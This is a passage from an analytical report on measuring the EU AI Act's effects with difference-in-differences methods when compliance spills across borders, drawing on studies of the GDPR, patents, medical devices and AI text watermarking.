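The division also multiplies the statistical noise. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 1 (the standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate). With an untouched comparison country, an estimate of −4 is four standard errors from zero, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With λ = 0.75, the researcher first gets −1 with a standard error of 1, and dividing both by 0.25 gives −4 with a standard error of 4. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −12 to +4. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take sixteen times as much data, and that works only if the noise comes from sampling too few users.

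In practice, researchers will have at best a range for λ, based on product tests and company disclosures. They can still use partial identification, which means reporting every effect that fits the data and the stated assumptions instead of a single number. If λ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, an estimate of −1 implies an effect between −2 and −10. The upper limit on λ matters far more than the lower one. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the largest possible effect to −20, and the possible effect grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Even if λ is between 0.5 and 0.9, accounting for sampling error widens the interval for the effect to about −30 to +10, which would be too wide to be useful to a legislator.

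Researchers can narrow the range by checking the counterfactual that each value of λ implies. An effect of −10 means that the EU, which had 8 incidents after the rule, would have had 18 without it. If nobody finds an 80 percent increase believable, λ cannot be as high as 0.9. Mealli and Viviens suggest limiting the trend directly. If incidents in the EU would have risen by between 0 and 4 without the rule, then the observed fall of 2 implies an effect between −2 and −6. This calculation uses no comparison country, so carry-over cannot distort it, but researchers must defend the limits of 0 and 4 using knowledge of the technology and its users.

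Sometimes knowing the direction of the spillover is enough to put a lower bound on the rule's benefit. If people abroad benefit from the rule or are unaffected by it, an estimate of −1 means that the rule prevented at least 1 incident per million in the EU. If the effect abroad is smaller in size than the effect in the EU, the estimate has the right sign, whatever the direction of the effect abroad. Mealli and Viviens find this second argument in Bleemer's study of California's 1998 ban on affirmative action at its public universities. The ban took places from underrepresented minority students and probably gave some to the comparison group, but that group was about four times as large, so the effect on each member should have been smaller.

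The same reasoning applies to displaced attacks, because a larger population dilutes them, but not to global compliance. A developer can extend a safeguard to a billion more people without weakening it for anyone, so λ can be close to 1 however large the comparison group is.

The correction no longer recovers the European law's effect if the United States has a law of its own. Suppose the American law reduces incidents in the United States by 2 per million, three quarters of each law's effect spills over to the other jurisdiction, and the effects add up. The EU's change is then 2 − 4 − 1.5 = −3.5, the American change is 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, and the estimate is −0.5. Dividing by 0.25 now gives −2, which is the difference between the European law's effect at home (−4) and the American law's (−2).

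The uncorrected estimate still measures the effect of changing one place's status while everywhere else stays the same, which Butts separates from the total effect of a policy. Suppose Denmark alone left the EU rule, while developers kept complying for the other member states and this carried 75 percent of the effect to everyone else. Danes would keep three quarters of the benefit and have 1 more incident per million. If the whole EU repealed the rule, the increase would be 4. A Danish minister who relied on the estimate of −1 would correctly predict the effect of Denmark's exit but greatly underestimate the effect of an EU-wide repeal.

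### Which existing methods carry over

Much of the statistical work on interference depends on finding people whom the treatment cannot have reached. Vaccination is the classic case because a vaccinated person also protects the neighbours. Researchers can compare unvaccinated people in partly vaccinated communities with people in communities where nobody had the vaccine. The approach in Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 paper, which Butts counts among the early work on spillovers in experiments, allows any amount of interference within a community but none between communities. Interference among EU member states would therefore not be a problem if the researcher treated the EU as one unit. But a developer that serves Europe and America with the same model puts both in the same community, leaving no separate community for comparison.

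Butts's own method requires only that spillovers fade with distance and that some places are too far away to be affected. Such spillovers could explain why two studies of Empowerment Zones, an American programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods, reached different results. One compared the zones with neighbourhoods whose applications had failed, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. If the zones also reduced poverty in the streets next to them, the second comparison would have understated their effect. Geographic distance doesn't help with frontier AI, because a model update reaches distant countries as easily as nearby ones. The method also allows other measures of distance, such as links in a supply chain, but Butts warns that it fails when a shock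 spreads through the whole economy.

Adding more comparison countries does not solve the problem either. Suppose an EU rule has an effect of −4 in the EU, with spillovers of −3 in Canada and −2 in Japan. Comparing the EU with each country gives −1 and −2. The results would be the same if the effect were −1 in the EU, zero in Canada and +1 in Japan. In *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, Wei (2026) proves in general that adding the same amount to the effect and to every spillover changes no comparison, however the researcher weights the countries. More countries can show where the rule had a larger or smaller effect, but they cannot show the part that all of them share, which is most of the effect when developers follow a rule worldwide.

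Wei therefore adds restrictions from outside the data and tests this approach using an Arizona law on verifying workers' employment status, which may have pushed migrants into the states that researchers used for comparison. An earlier study reported that the targeted group's share of the population fell by 1.50 percentage points. Wei caps the total response in other states at one, two or four times the size of that group in Arizona. Under every cap, the data are consistent with the original figure, with no effect and with an effect in the opposite direction. A similar cap would make sense for displaced attacks, because an attacker who moves from European to Canadian targets is not attacking both at full capacity. There is no natural cap on the response for global compliance.

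Synthetic control can make the bias worse. It gives more weight to countries whose outcomes track those of the treated place, and as Cao and Dowd point out, those countries may have the largest spillovers. Their method can often handle a pool in which every country is affected, but the researcher then has to specify more about how the spillovers are distributed. For example, the researcher could assume that spillovers rise with a country's use of frontier models. But the harm from new models probably rises with use too, so it would be hard to tell a large spillover from a weak trend in harm.

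Methods for imperfect parallel trends apply only partly here. *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) studied American gun laws by replacing exact assumptions with limits on how much crime could vary across time and space. Rambachan and Roth later built on this by using past data to set the limit. In the version that *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes, the researcher assumes that the trends diverge after the law by at most M times their largest divergence before it. Setting M to 0 gives exact parallel trends.

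Suppose the EU and the comparison country never diverged by more than 0.5 incidents before the rule. With M = 1, an estimate of −1 becomes a range from −1.5 to −0.5. The true effect of −4 is far outside this range, and M would have to be at least 6 to include it. The earlier data would give no reason to choose such a large M, because the carry-over began with the rule. The method remains useful for ordinary differences in trend, and researchers can combine it with a range for λ. With M = 1 and λ between 0.5 and 0.9, the effect lies between −1 and −15.

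Roth and colleagues describe an alternative that uses two comparison groups, one whose outcome would have grown faster than the treated group's and one whose outcome would have grown more slowly. Suppose incidents would have risen by 1 in one comparison country and by 3 in the other. If the EU's regulation affects neither country, its estimated effect is between −3 and −5. If 75 percent of the effect reaches both countries, the range becomes 0 to −2, which again excludes the true effect of −4. Both ends of the range shift by the same amount, so the researcher can't detect the error from its width.

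*Causal Identification under Interference* (Owusu and Avila Márquez, 2026) shows that standard methods can still recover the average effect of a unit's own treatment despite interference, provided that each unit's treatment is independent of the others'. In its simulated labour market, based on Tuscan temporary-agency workers, agency work raised the chance of a permanent contract by 0.18. The bias was zero when workers took agency jobs independently of each other, and 0.158 when a strong regional shock made their entry into agency work correlated. The AI Act is close to the worst case because it covers all member states at once, so one state's treatment predicts every other's.

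The most transferable idea in their paper is the breakdown point, the size of violation at which a conclusion stops holding. Suppose a legislator thinks the EU rule is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 2 incidents per million. With an estimate of −1, the rule meets that standard only if λ is at least 0.5. People who disagree about the rule can then argue about whether at least half of its effect crosses the border, which is a more manageable question than the exact value of λ.

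### One treated bloc

Evaluators would struggle to isolate the effect of EU law even if λ were zero, because the EU is a single treated unit. Its 27 member states are not 27 independent tests, since they came under the same law at the same time and share other shocks, such as a criminal group that spends a year attacking European hospitals. If events specific to the EU typically move its incident rate by 1 per million from one period to the next, an estimate of −1 could easily reflect those events rather than the law, however many people the researcher observes.

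Standard formulas understate this uncertainty. They estimate the noise in each group from the differences among its members, so when the treated group has only one member, they put its noise at zero. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated one treated unit and 100 untreated ones with no true effect. A test that should have had a false positive rate of 5 percent had a rate of 84 percent. With five treated units, the rate was still 15 percent. The paper recommends that researchers with a single treated unit not report the usual clustered standard errors.

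The alternatives each have a weakness in this case. Conley and Taber's method uses the spread of changes among the comparison countries to judge how much the EU might have changed by chance. It needs many comparison countries, and its standard form assumes they are as noisy as the EU. An average over 450 million people usually fluctuates less than an average over 5 million, so a pool of mostly small countries would make the EU look noisier than it is, and the test would miss real effects. Ferman and Pinto correct for differences in size, but their correction also needs a large pool.

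Researchers can instead estimate the noise from the EU's own data before the rule, which avoids assumptions about other countries. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, this usually requires a long, stable series. There are only a few years of data on frontier models, and each major release in that time may have changed the pattern.

Hagemann's method seems more promising for AI rules. It works with a small, fixed number of units as long as each contains many observations, which national data on users could supply. The researcher sets a limit on how much noisier the treated unit could be than the least noisy comparison unit, then raises it until the finding is no longer statistically significant. Readers can then judge whether that limit is plausible, as they can with a range for λ.

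None of these methods detects carry-over. If λ is 0.75 in every comparison country, those countries all end up near 9 incidents per million, their changes look alike, and the researcher reports an effect of −1 with a narrow interval. If λ varies between countries, the interval is wider but still centred on the wrong number. Collecting more data would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

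## Studies that compare the EU with other places

Researchers have compared the EU with other countries to estimate how the AI Act and earlier EU laws affected patents, investment, device approvals and web tracking. None of these outcomes measures frontier safety. Researchers use them partly because they can be assigned to countries, for example by a patent applicant's address or a start-up's headquarters. But the studies show how much a result can depend on which places researchers use to represent an unregulated Europe.

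### Patents after the GDPR, the Green Deal and the AI Act

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) test the common claim that EU regulation suppresses innovation. They use 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study three policies: the GDPR, the European Green Deal (a climate programme announced in December 2019) and the AI Act. For each policy, they identify patents in the affected field and compare their growth in the EU with growth elsewhere.

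| Policy and date used | Field | EU | United States | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | Privacy technology | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal, 2019 | Climate technology | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act, 2021 | Core AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

The paper stresses that EU patenting did not fall in any of the three fields and that the EU outgrew the United States in climate technology and AI. But AI patenting grew by roughly 80 to 100 percent everywhere, so the lack of a fall in the EU is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. The favourable comparison also depends on choosing the United States. EU growth in AI patenting was 19 percentage points higher than in the United States but 4 points lower than in the rest of the world, and the comparison with the rest of the world would suggest that the Act slightly slowed European AI.

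The AI figures compare 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the "after" period is a single year, more than a quarter of which came before the proposal. The Act was not in force anywhere in 2021, even in the EU, so the figures show at most how inventors reacted to a draft. That draft did not yet include the duties on general-purpose models.

Even for that purpose, the American comparison is doubtful, because the data cover only applications for European patents. An American company that applies for one presumably hopes to sell or license something in Europe. The draft covered foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU, so these applicants had more reason to react to it than most American inventors. If the draft made the European market less attractive, American applications could have fallen as much as European ones, or even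 further, since a European company is less likely to give up its home market. In that case, the EU would have gained its lead because American companies were losing interest in Europe. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the 19-point lead does not rule it out.

Tomić and Dragičević repeat the comparison using only patents they consider higher in quality, which have applicants from more than one country or at least three inventors. This reverses the GDPR result, with EU privacy patents growing by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. But the filter also makes interference more likely. A patent owned jointly by a German and an American company counts partly towards each country's total, so any effect of a European law on their joint work changes both sides of the comparison.

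The paper's synthetic control should handle the choice of comparison better. It has only eleven donors: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. The 33-country panel mentioned in the abstract is for a separate analysis of research spending. For the AI Act, the synthetic EU is 50 percent the United States, 22 percent Britain, 19 percent South Korea and 10 percent Switzerland, in rounded shares. None of these four had a frontier AI law in 2021, so their main exposure to AI regulation was through companies that hoped to sell in Europe.

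The EU's AI patent share ended up 3.8 percentage points above that of the mixture. This gap ranked seventh among the twelve places tested, with a p-value of 0.583, so it was not unusual. The mixture's typical error before 2021 was 0.050, which appears to mean 5 percentage points. If so, the estimated effect is smaller than the usual difference between the EU and the mixture. With eleven donors, the lowest possible p-value was 0.083. The paper acknowledges that one year of later data prevents stronger claims.

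The same donor pool is less suitable for the GDPR because two of its countries were also subject to the law. Britain was still a member state when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018 and kept its rules after leaving, and Norway applies it as a member of the European Economic Area. Neither country received any weight in the synthetic EU, which was 70 percent the United States and 30 percent Japan, but both remained in the group used to judge whether the result, a fall of 4.6 percentage points, was unusual. It ranked third of twelve. The United States also had similar rules for part of the period, because California's privacy law took effect in January 2020.

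Companies may also have reacted before the dates in the table. Tomić and Dragičević counted 17 EU policy documents on AI between 2005 and 2023 and found that the running total predicted European AI patents much better than a simple before-and-after marker for the Act. They think companies were responding to the EU's growing commitment to the field. If they are right, the no-anticipation assumption fails and the 2016–2020 baseline already contains part of the effect. But policy documents and AI patents both multiplied in those years, so they would have risen together even if neither had influenced the other.

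The EU was also spending heavily on AI research and computer chips at the time. The correlation between this spending and the regulation was above 0.95, too high for the study to separate their effects. The study therefore treats the AI result as the combined effect of regulation and industrial policy.

The analysis of research spending attributes only 1.7 percent of the gap between the EU and the United States to strict regulation. It measures strictness with an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers barriers to competition in general. Its data end in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so it does not estimate the Act's effect. The study gives fair grounds for doubting that European patenting collapsed after these policies, but its AI result is too early and too imprecise to support the paper's stronger conclusion that regulation fostered innovation when the EU combined it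 with industrial policy.

### Reactions to the announcement of the AI Act

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for a reaction to the same announcement in healthcare by comparing three outcomes before and after it: regulatory approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, new patent filings, and venture capital for young and small AI healthcare companies in the EU. Their six years of data come from the US Food and Drug Administration, the OECD, the Health AI Register and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database.

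Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD data, where averages differed between EU and non-EU countries. The two groups may have differed before the announcement, so this difference does not show that the announcement had an effect. They conclude that the announcement did not significantly change the number of approved devices in the EU, although earlier research had suggested it did.

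This could mean that the Act does not harm medical innovation, or that the study came too early. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, which include many medical devices, will not apply until August 2028, so companies seeking approval in 2022 or 2023 did not have to comply with them. Some companies may have postponed investment because of the coming rules, while others may have hurried to sell their products because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin. These reactions would cancel out in a count of approvals even if the announcement had changed many companies' plans.

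Global sales could also hide an effect of the AI Act. Suppose a company in Boston develops an AI system for reading scans and expects to sell it in both America and Germany. If the Act leads the company to delay the product by a year, approvals fall in both places and a comparison between them would show no difference. This is the same carry-over problem, but it arises during product development, before either regulator has seen the device. Comparing the EU only with its own past would avoid this problem. However, new EU rules for all medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and they could have affected approvals more than an AI law that was still distant.

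The usefulness of a null result also depends on its precision. A null result is informative if the data rule out any fall in approvals larger than 2 percent, but not if they are compatible with anything from a 30 percent fall to a 30 percent rise. Six years of data contain few observations unless researchers count by month or quarter, and monthly approvals of a narrow class of devices are erratic.

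Share prices can show the effects of regulation before duties apply, because investors react to duties they expect. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an IMF working paper from August 2026, examined stock returns around the April 2021 proposal. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns, especially where high-risk AI was involved. The paper attributes this to the value of experience with European regulators.

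This design compares companies with different degrees of exposure, so it does not need an untreated country. But if investors thought the Act would help experienced companies take customers from inexperienced ones, the comparison would show which group was expected to do better, without showing whether the Act raised or lowered the value of the industry as a whole. It also measures investors' 2021 expectations about profits, which may have little relation to the law's effects since then.

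Ion (2025), a thesis at Central European University, used difference-in-differences to compare how businesses adopt AI in France, the regulated country, and Britain, the lightly regulated one. France and Britain are a natural comparison because their economies are similar. When Ion completed the thesis in June 2025, the AI Act's bans on certain practices had applied for only four months and its duties on general-purpose models had not begun. French and British businesses were also largely buying AI from the same American companies. The AI Act would therefore be among the less likely causes of any difference in adoption between the two countries.

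### How far the GDPR spread beyond its legal reach

Privacy researchers have directly measured how an EU law affected a group it did not bind. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, before and after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. When someone opens a web page, it usually contacts other companies' servers for advertisements, visitor statistics or videos. These third-party requests can pass on data about the visitor, and some place a cookie, a small file that lets the other company recognise the device later.

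Peukert and colleagues sorted the websites by the location of their owners and audiences. The GDPR applies if either is in the EU, so only non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, about 62 percent of the sample, fall outside it. The researchers treated these websites as another group that might have responded to the law, rather than as the control group, as most evaluators would have. They then estimated how far each group's requests departed from its own earlier trend when the law took effect.

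| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Third-party domains contacted | Those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside EU | Outside EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

If the researchers had used the last group as an untreated comparison for the first, they would have estimated an effect of −7.6 − (−2.2) = −5.4 percent. If the GDPR caused the whole fall in both groups, the carry-over share is 2.2 / 7.6, or about 0.29, and this comparison would miss that fraction of the effect. For cookies, the share is 0.30. If the researchers had used all foreign websites as controls, including those with European audiences, they would have missed even more of the effect.

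Something other than the GDPR could have reduced tracking on every website at the same time, including those outside the law's reach. In that case, the fall on those websites would not be a spillover, the subtraction would be correct, and −5.4 percent would be the true effect. Peukert and colleagues therefore looked for other causes. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users' data, broke in March 2018. Requests to Facebook declined somewhat in most groups after that, but much more when the GDPR took effect in May. Comparing only the last reading before the law (1 May) with the first one after it (1 June) gave similar results to the main analysis, so any other cause would have to have acted within those same few weeks.

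As another test, Peukert and colleagues looked at online piracy websites. Their owners already operate in a legal grey area and have little reason to care about the GDPR, but their visitors use the same browsers as everyone else. The researchers found no significant change on these sites, which makes a general shock to the web less likely as an explanation. The test is imperfect because piracy sites may rely on different advertising companies. The researchers say that a valid control group is hard to find and that strong causal claims are difficult, but they think their short-run estimates are close to the GDPR's effect.

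The main dataset came from computers in California, so it recorded what a Californian visitor would encounter. A website that switched off trackers only for Europeans would have appeared unchanged, which could make the effect within the EU look smaller than it was and the carry-over share look larger. A second dataset, from a browser plug-in used in both Europe and America, again showed a reduction for visitors in both places. The researchers had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so the law may have applied to some websites in the fourth group after all. In either case, an evaluator could not treat these websites as an untouched comparison group.

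Peukert and colleagues suggest several reasons why a foreign website might follow a law that does not bind it. Keeping two versions costs money, the website's own government may soon pass a similar law, and the website may want to enter the European market later without rebuilding its service. All of these reasons could apply to an AI developer. But a website can remove a tracker for one region with a small software change, while keeping two versions of a model would cost more if a duty affects pretraining or security. The carry-over share of 0.29 is therefore probably too low for such duties.

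The spillover was also partly temporary. On websites that the GDPR did not cover, cookie use had returned to about its earlier level by October 2018, and third-party requests had risen well above theirs by November. Cookie use stayed lower on the websites that the law covered. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) found a different pattern among news and media sites. Tracking fell at first in both the United States and the EU, but rebounded on the European sites after several months. The share of the effect that carries over therefore depends on the kind of website and the months studied.

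More recent evidence suggests that large websites now treat European visitors differently. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reported in April 2026 on researchers who visited 525 globally popular sites from ten places. Visitors in the EU encountered 50.5 percent fewer tracker connections on average than visitors elsewhere. The average was 4.2 per site in Germany, 5.3 in Spain and 11.7 in California. These figures show a regional difference in the product, but they don't show the GDPR's full effect, because the law may also have reduced tracking in California. If the California average would have been 13 without the GDPR, for example, comparing Germany with California would leave out that reduction.

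An EU law can reduce or increase investment elsewhere. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that after the GDPR, European investors made fewer deals in both American and European ventures. The law therefore affected American ventures, even though many of them would have had no European customers. American investors' deals at home rose from about 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect, while their deals in Europe fell from around 80 a month to 50. Some of that money may have moved from Europe to America, though American investment was growing anyway.

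A comparison of the European and American markets would understate the damage to European ventures if European investors withdrew from both, and overstate it if American investors moved their money home. Both could have happened, and which effect was larger cannot be determined from the totals for each market. Researchers studying investment in AI companies after the AI Act would likewise not know in which direction their estimate was wrong.

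Economists have often used North American websites or users as the control group for the GDPR, and some acknowledge that the law probably affected them too. Where the spillover runs in the same direction as the effect in the EU, as it did for web tracking, their estimates are likely to be too small. Dividing them all by 0.71 would not be a reliable correction, because that figure comes from immediate changes in third-party requests. The spillover for sales, visits or investment could be quite different, since a foreign website can remove a tracker without losing visitors.

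This method would be difficult to apply to frontier AI. Peukert and colleagues measured more than 110,000 websites twice a month, and the law they studied had effects that appeared suddenly. They found that websites had not made significant changes when the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, two years before it applied. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, who release major models a few times a year and had been preparing for the AI Act long before its duties began.

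### The duties on general-purpose models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated the causal effect of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The closest research describes what developers and others wrote after the duties took effect.

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They examined more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, mostly dating from before 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Just over 1,500 mentioned the AI Act. The descriptions mainly stated that a model complied or that its users were responsible for compliance, without explaining how anyone had achieved it. Some stated that the Act did not apply because the model was not general-purpose.

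These numbers don't show that the Act had little effect. Most models on the platform are small, and the duties don't cover many of them. A developer can also comply without mentioning the law. The study has no comparison group, and adding one by country would be hard because a model uploaded by a French university is also available in the United States. The study also mainly covers open models, since the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be downloaded from the platform.

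*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) evaluates five of the training-data summaries that developers must now publish. It identifies which parts of the Commission's template developers filled in adequately and where they had difficulty. Researchers do not need a comparison country to show that the duty to publish caused these documents to exist, since nobody would complete a Commission template without it. But the quality of the summaries does not show whether the duty changed which data developers used or made their models any safer.

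A researcher repeating the LSE synthetic control for the duties that began in 2025 would have fewer countries to choose from. The United States and South Korea, which made up 69 percent of the earlier synthetic EU, are no longer suitable, and neither are China and Norway. Japan is a borderline case. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies.

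Their framework scores the written AI policies of seven countries and the EU, including five of the eleven donors, and could help a researcher decide which donors to exclude. It does not estimate the policies' effects or measure how developers respond to foreign laws. Excluding Japan along with the other four would leave at most six donors: Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Switzerland and Taiwan. With six donors, the p-value could not fall below about 0.14, however large the effect. People in all six also use models from the developers that the AI Act binds.

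## Text watermarks that one developer applies worldwide and another only in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Anthropic responded by marking Claude's text worldwide, and OpenAI by marking ChatGPT's text only in the EU. ChatGPT users outside the EU therefore form a large comparison group who use the same product without the mark, and such groups are rare in frontier AI.

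### The marking duty and the code

*EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and routine help such as spell-checking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

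A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, sets out how providers can comply. It normally calls for two marking techniques, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, but only one for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. Texts of under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) are exempt. Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks. By 2 February 2027 these detectors must work together, so that nobody needs to try each company's detector separately.

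### How a text watermark works

A model often has several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, that number is calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text agrees with them more often than it would by chance. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces Claude's method to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022.

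Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because each token adds evidence. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scoring scheme in which each token of unmarked text gets a score that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the watermark raises the average to 1.2, a marked text of 200 tokens scores about 240 instead of 200, nearly three standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A marked text of 50 tokens scores about 60 instead of 50, and unmarked text of the same length scores that high about one time in twelve.

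Watermarking also requires text that could plausibly continue in more than one way. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so the key cannot influence what the model writes. Mathematics, factual passages and most code therefore carry a weaker mark than essays do.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do

Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 and said it would apply the mark globally at launch because it lacked "a durable way to scope it by region". The policy had not changed by early December. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text now carries the mark, including many released before August. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The mark also covers text from Claude when customers use it through Amazon's, Google's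 or Microsoft's cloud services, except possibly for one old model.

Google started much earlier, announcing text watermarking for the Gemini app and website in May 2024, eleven weeks before the AI Act entered into force (Google DeepMind, 2024). It mentioned no regional limit. The evidence is weaker for text generated through Gemini's programming interface (API). In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a respondent first said that this text is not watermarked, then checked with "the team" and said that it is.

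OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. The mark covers "eligible" users on all plans, but Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company did not publish the criteria. API customers anywhere can turn the mark on for some models, but it is off by default. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI has not said whether the mark will become a worldwide default. The policy appears unchanged as of early December.

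| Developer | Text in the EU | Text elsewhere | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marked | Marked | August 2026 for new models, older ones since |
| Google | Marked | Apparently marked | May 2024 in the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | Marked for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users | Unmarked, unless an API customer chooses otherwise | Announced October 2026 |

Under these policies, a regional comparison gives different estimates of the same duty's effect for different developers. Suppose the outcome is the share of new text that carries a watermark, and the rollouts are complete. For OpenAI's consumer products, the EU goes from 0 to 100 percent while other places stay at 0, so the carry-over share λ is 0 and the comparison correctly gives an effect of 100 percentage points. For Claude, both regions go from 0 to 100 percent, so λ is 1 and the comparison gives zero. Averaging the two developers'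 estimates would give half the true effect. For Gemini, the comparison also gives zero, which may be close to the truth because Google marked text before it had to.

Other evidence makes it fairly clear that the duty caused the two newer watermarks. Anthropic says it added its watermark to comply with the Act. In 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. OpenAI later introduced a newer watermark by default only where the law required one. None of this reveals much about duties that apply to training, testing or security, because developers do that work once for all markets.

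### The triple difference

Researchers can study the effect of the EU-only watermark. The simplest design compares ChatGPT users in the EU with those elsewhere, before and after the rollout. The United States is a reasonable comparison because, according to CEPA, it has no federal marking requirement and California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. China would be a poor comparison because it requires both visible and hidden marks.

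This comparison fails if something else happens to European users in the same weeks. News about the marking rules might make Europeans more suspicious of all chatbots, for instance. Claude can help here. Its users in both regions get marked text, so a change in the gap between European and other Claude users should come from something other than OpenAI's watermark. Subtracting that change gives a triple difference:

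Effect = (ChatGPT's change in the EU − ChatGPT's change elsewhere) − (Claude's change in the EU − Claude's change elsewhere)

In an invented example, the outcome is the percentage of rated answers that receive a thumbs-up.

| | EU, before and after | Elsewhere, before and after | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80 to 79 | 81 to 82 | −2 |
| Claude | 82 to 82 | 83 to 84 | −1 |

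The comparison within ChatGPT suggests that the watermark lowered approval by 2 points. But Claude's European users also became 1 point less satisfied relative to its other users, so the triple difference is −2 − (−1) = −1 point.

The design requires that, without OpenAI's watermark, the gap between European and other users would have changed by the same amount at ChatGPT as at Claude. The two groups need not follow parallel trends. Any effect of Claude's own watermark must also change equally in both regions, a condition that could fail because Anthropic was extending the mark to older models during the autumn. If the extension lowered approval by 0.5 points among Europeans and 0.2 points among others, the Claude term would contain −0.3 points unrelated to a shared European shock, and a true effect of −1 point would be estimated as −0.7.

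Google could be the better second developer, because its Gemini app has marked text since 2024 and so its users experienced no comparable change in October. But Google may have changed something else in Europe. Belfiore's *IA générative* (2026) reported in July that Google had signed the code and would soon mark and label all content there. A careful researcher would calculate the triple difference separately with Claude and with Gemini. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of these products does not show what would have happened at ChatGPT.

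The extra subtraction also adds noise. If each of the four changes has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the standard error is about 0.7 for the comparison within ChatGPT and 1 for the triple difference. To reach the same precision, the triple difference needs twice as many users in each of four groups instead of two, or four times as many users in total. The triple difference is worth using only if European shocks common to both chatbots are a serious concern.

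### Outcomes worth measuring

User ratings are the easiest outcome to define, but better evidence on them already exists than a triple difference could provide. Google watermarked the responses to a portion of Gemini's traffic and compared their ratings with those of unwatermarked responses. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports no significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates across close to 20 million responses. OpenAI uses a different method, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT, but that method is also meant to leave quality unchanged. Ratings are therefore most useful as a check on the triple-difference design. If it showed a large fall in approval among European ChatGPT users, the cause would more likely be something else specific to OpenAI in Europe than the watermark's effect on wording.

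The watermark could have a larger effect on whether people use ChatGPT at all. According to The Verge, some users had said they would use it less if it included watermarks. The triple difference may overstate this loss, because people who leave ChatGPT may go to Claude. If the watermark makes 2 of every 100 European users switch, ChatGPT's European count falls by 2, Claude's rises by 2, and the triple difference is −4, twice ChatGPT's actual loss. The comparison within ChatGPT is safer for measuring switching. Someone who wants unmarked text would also gain little by moving to Claude or Gemini, so a researcher should look for growth in products built on OpenAI's API and in models that people run on their own computers.

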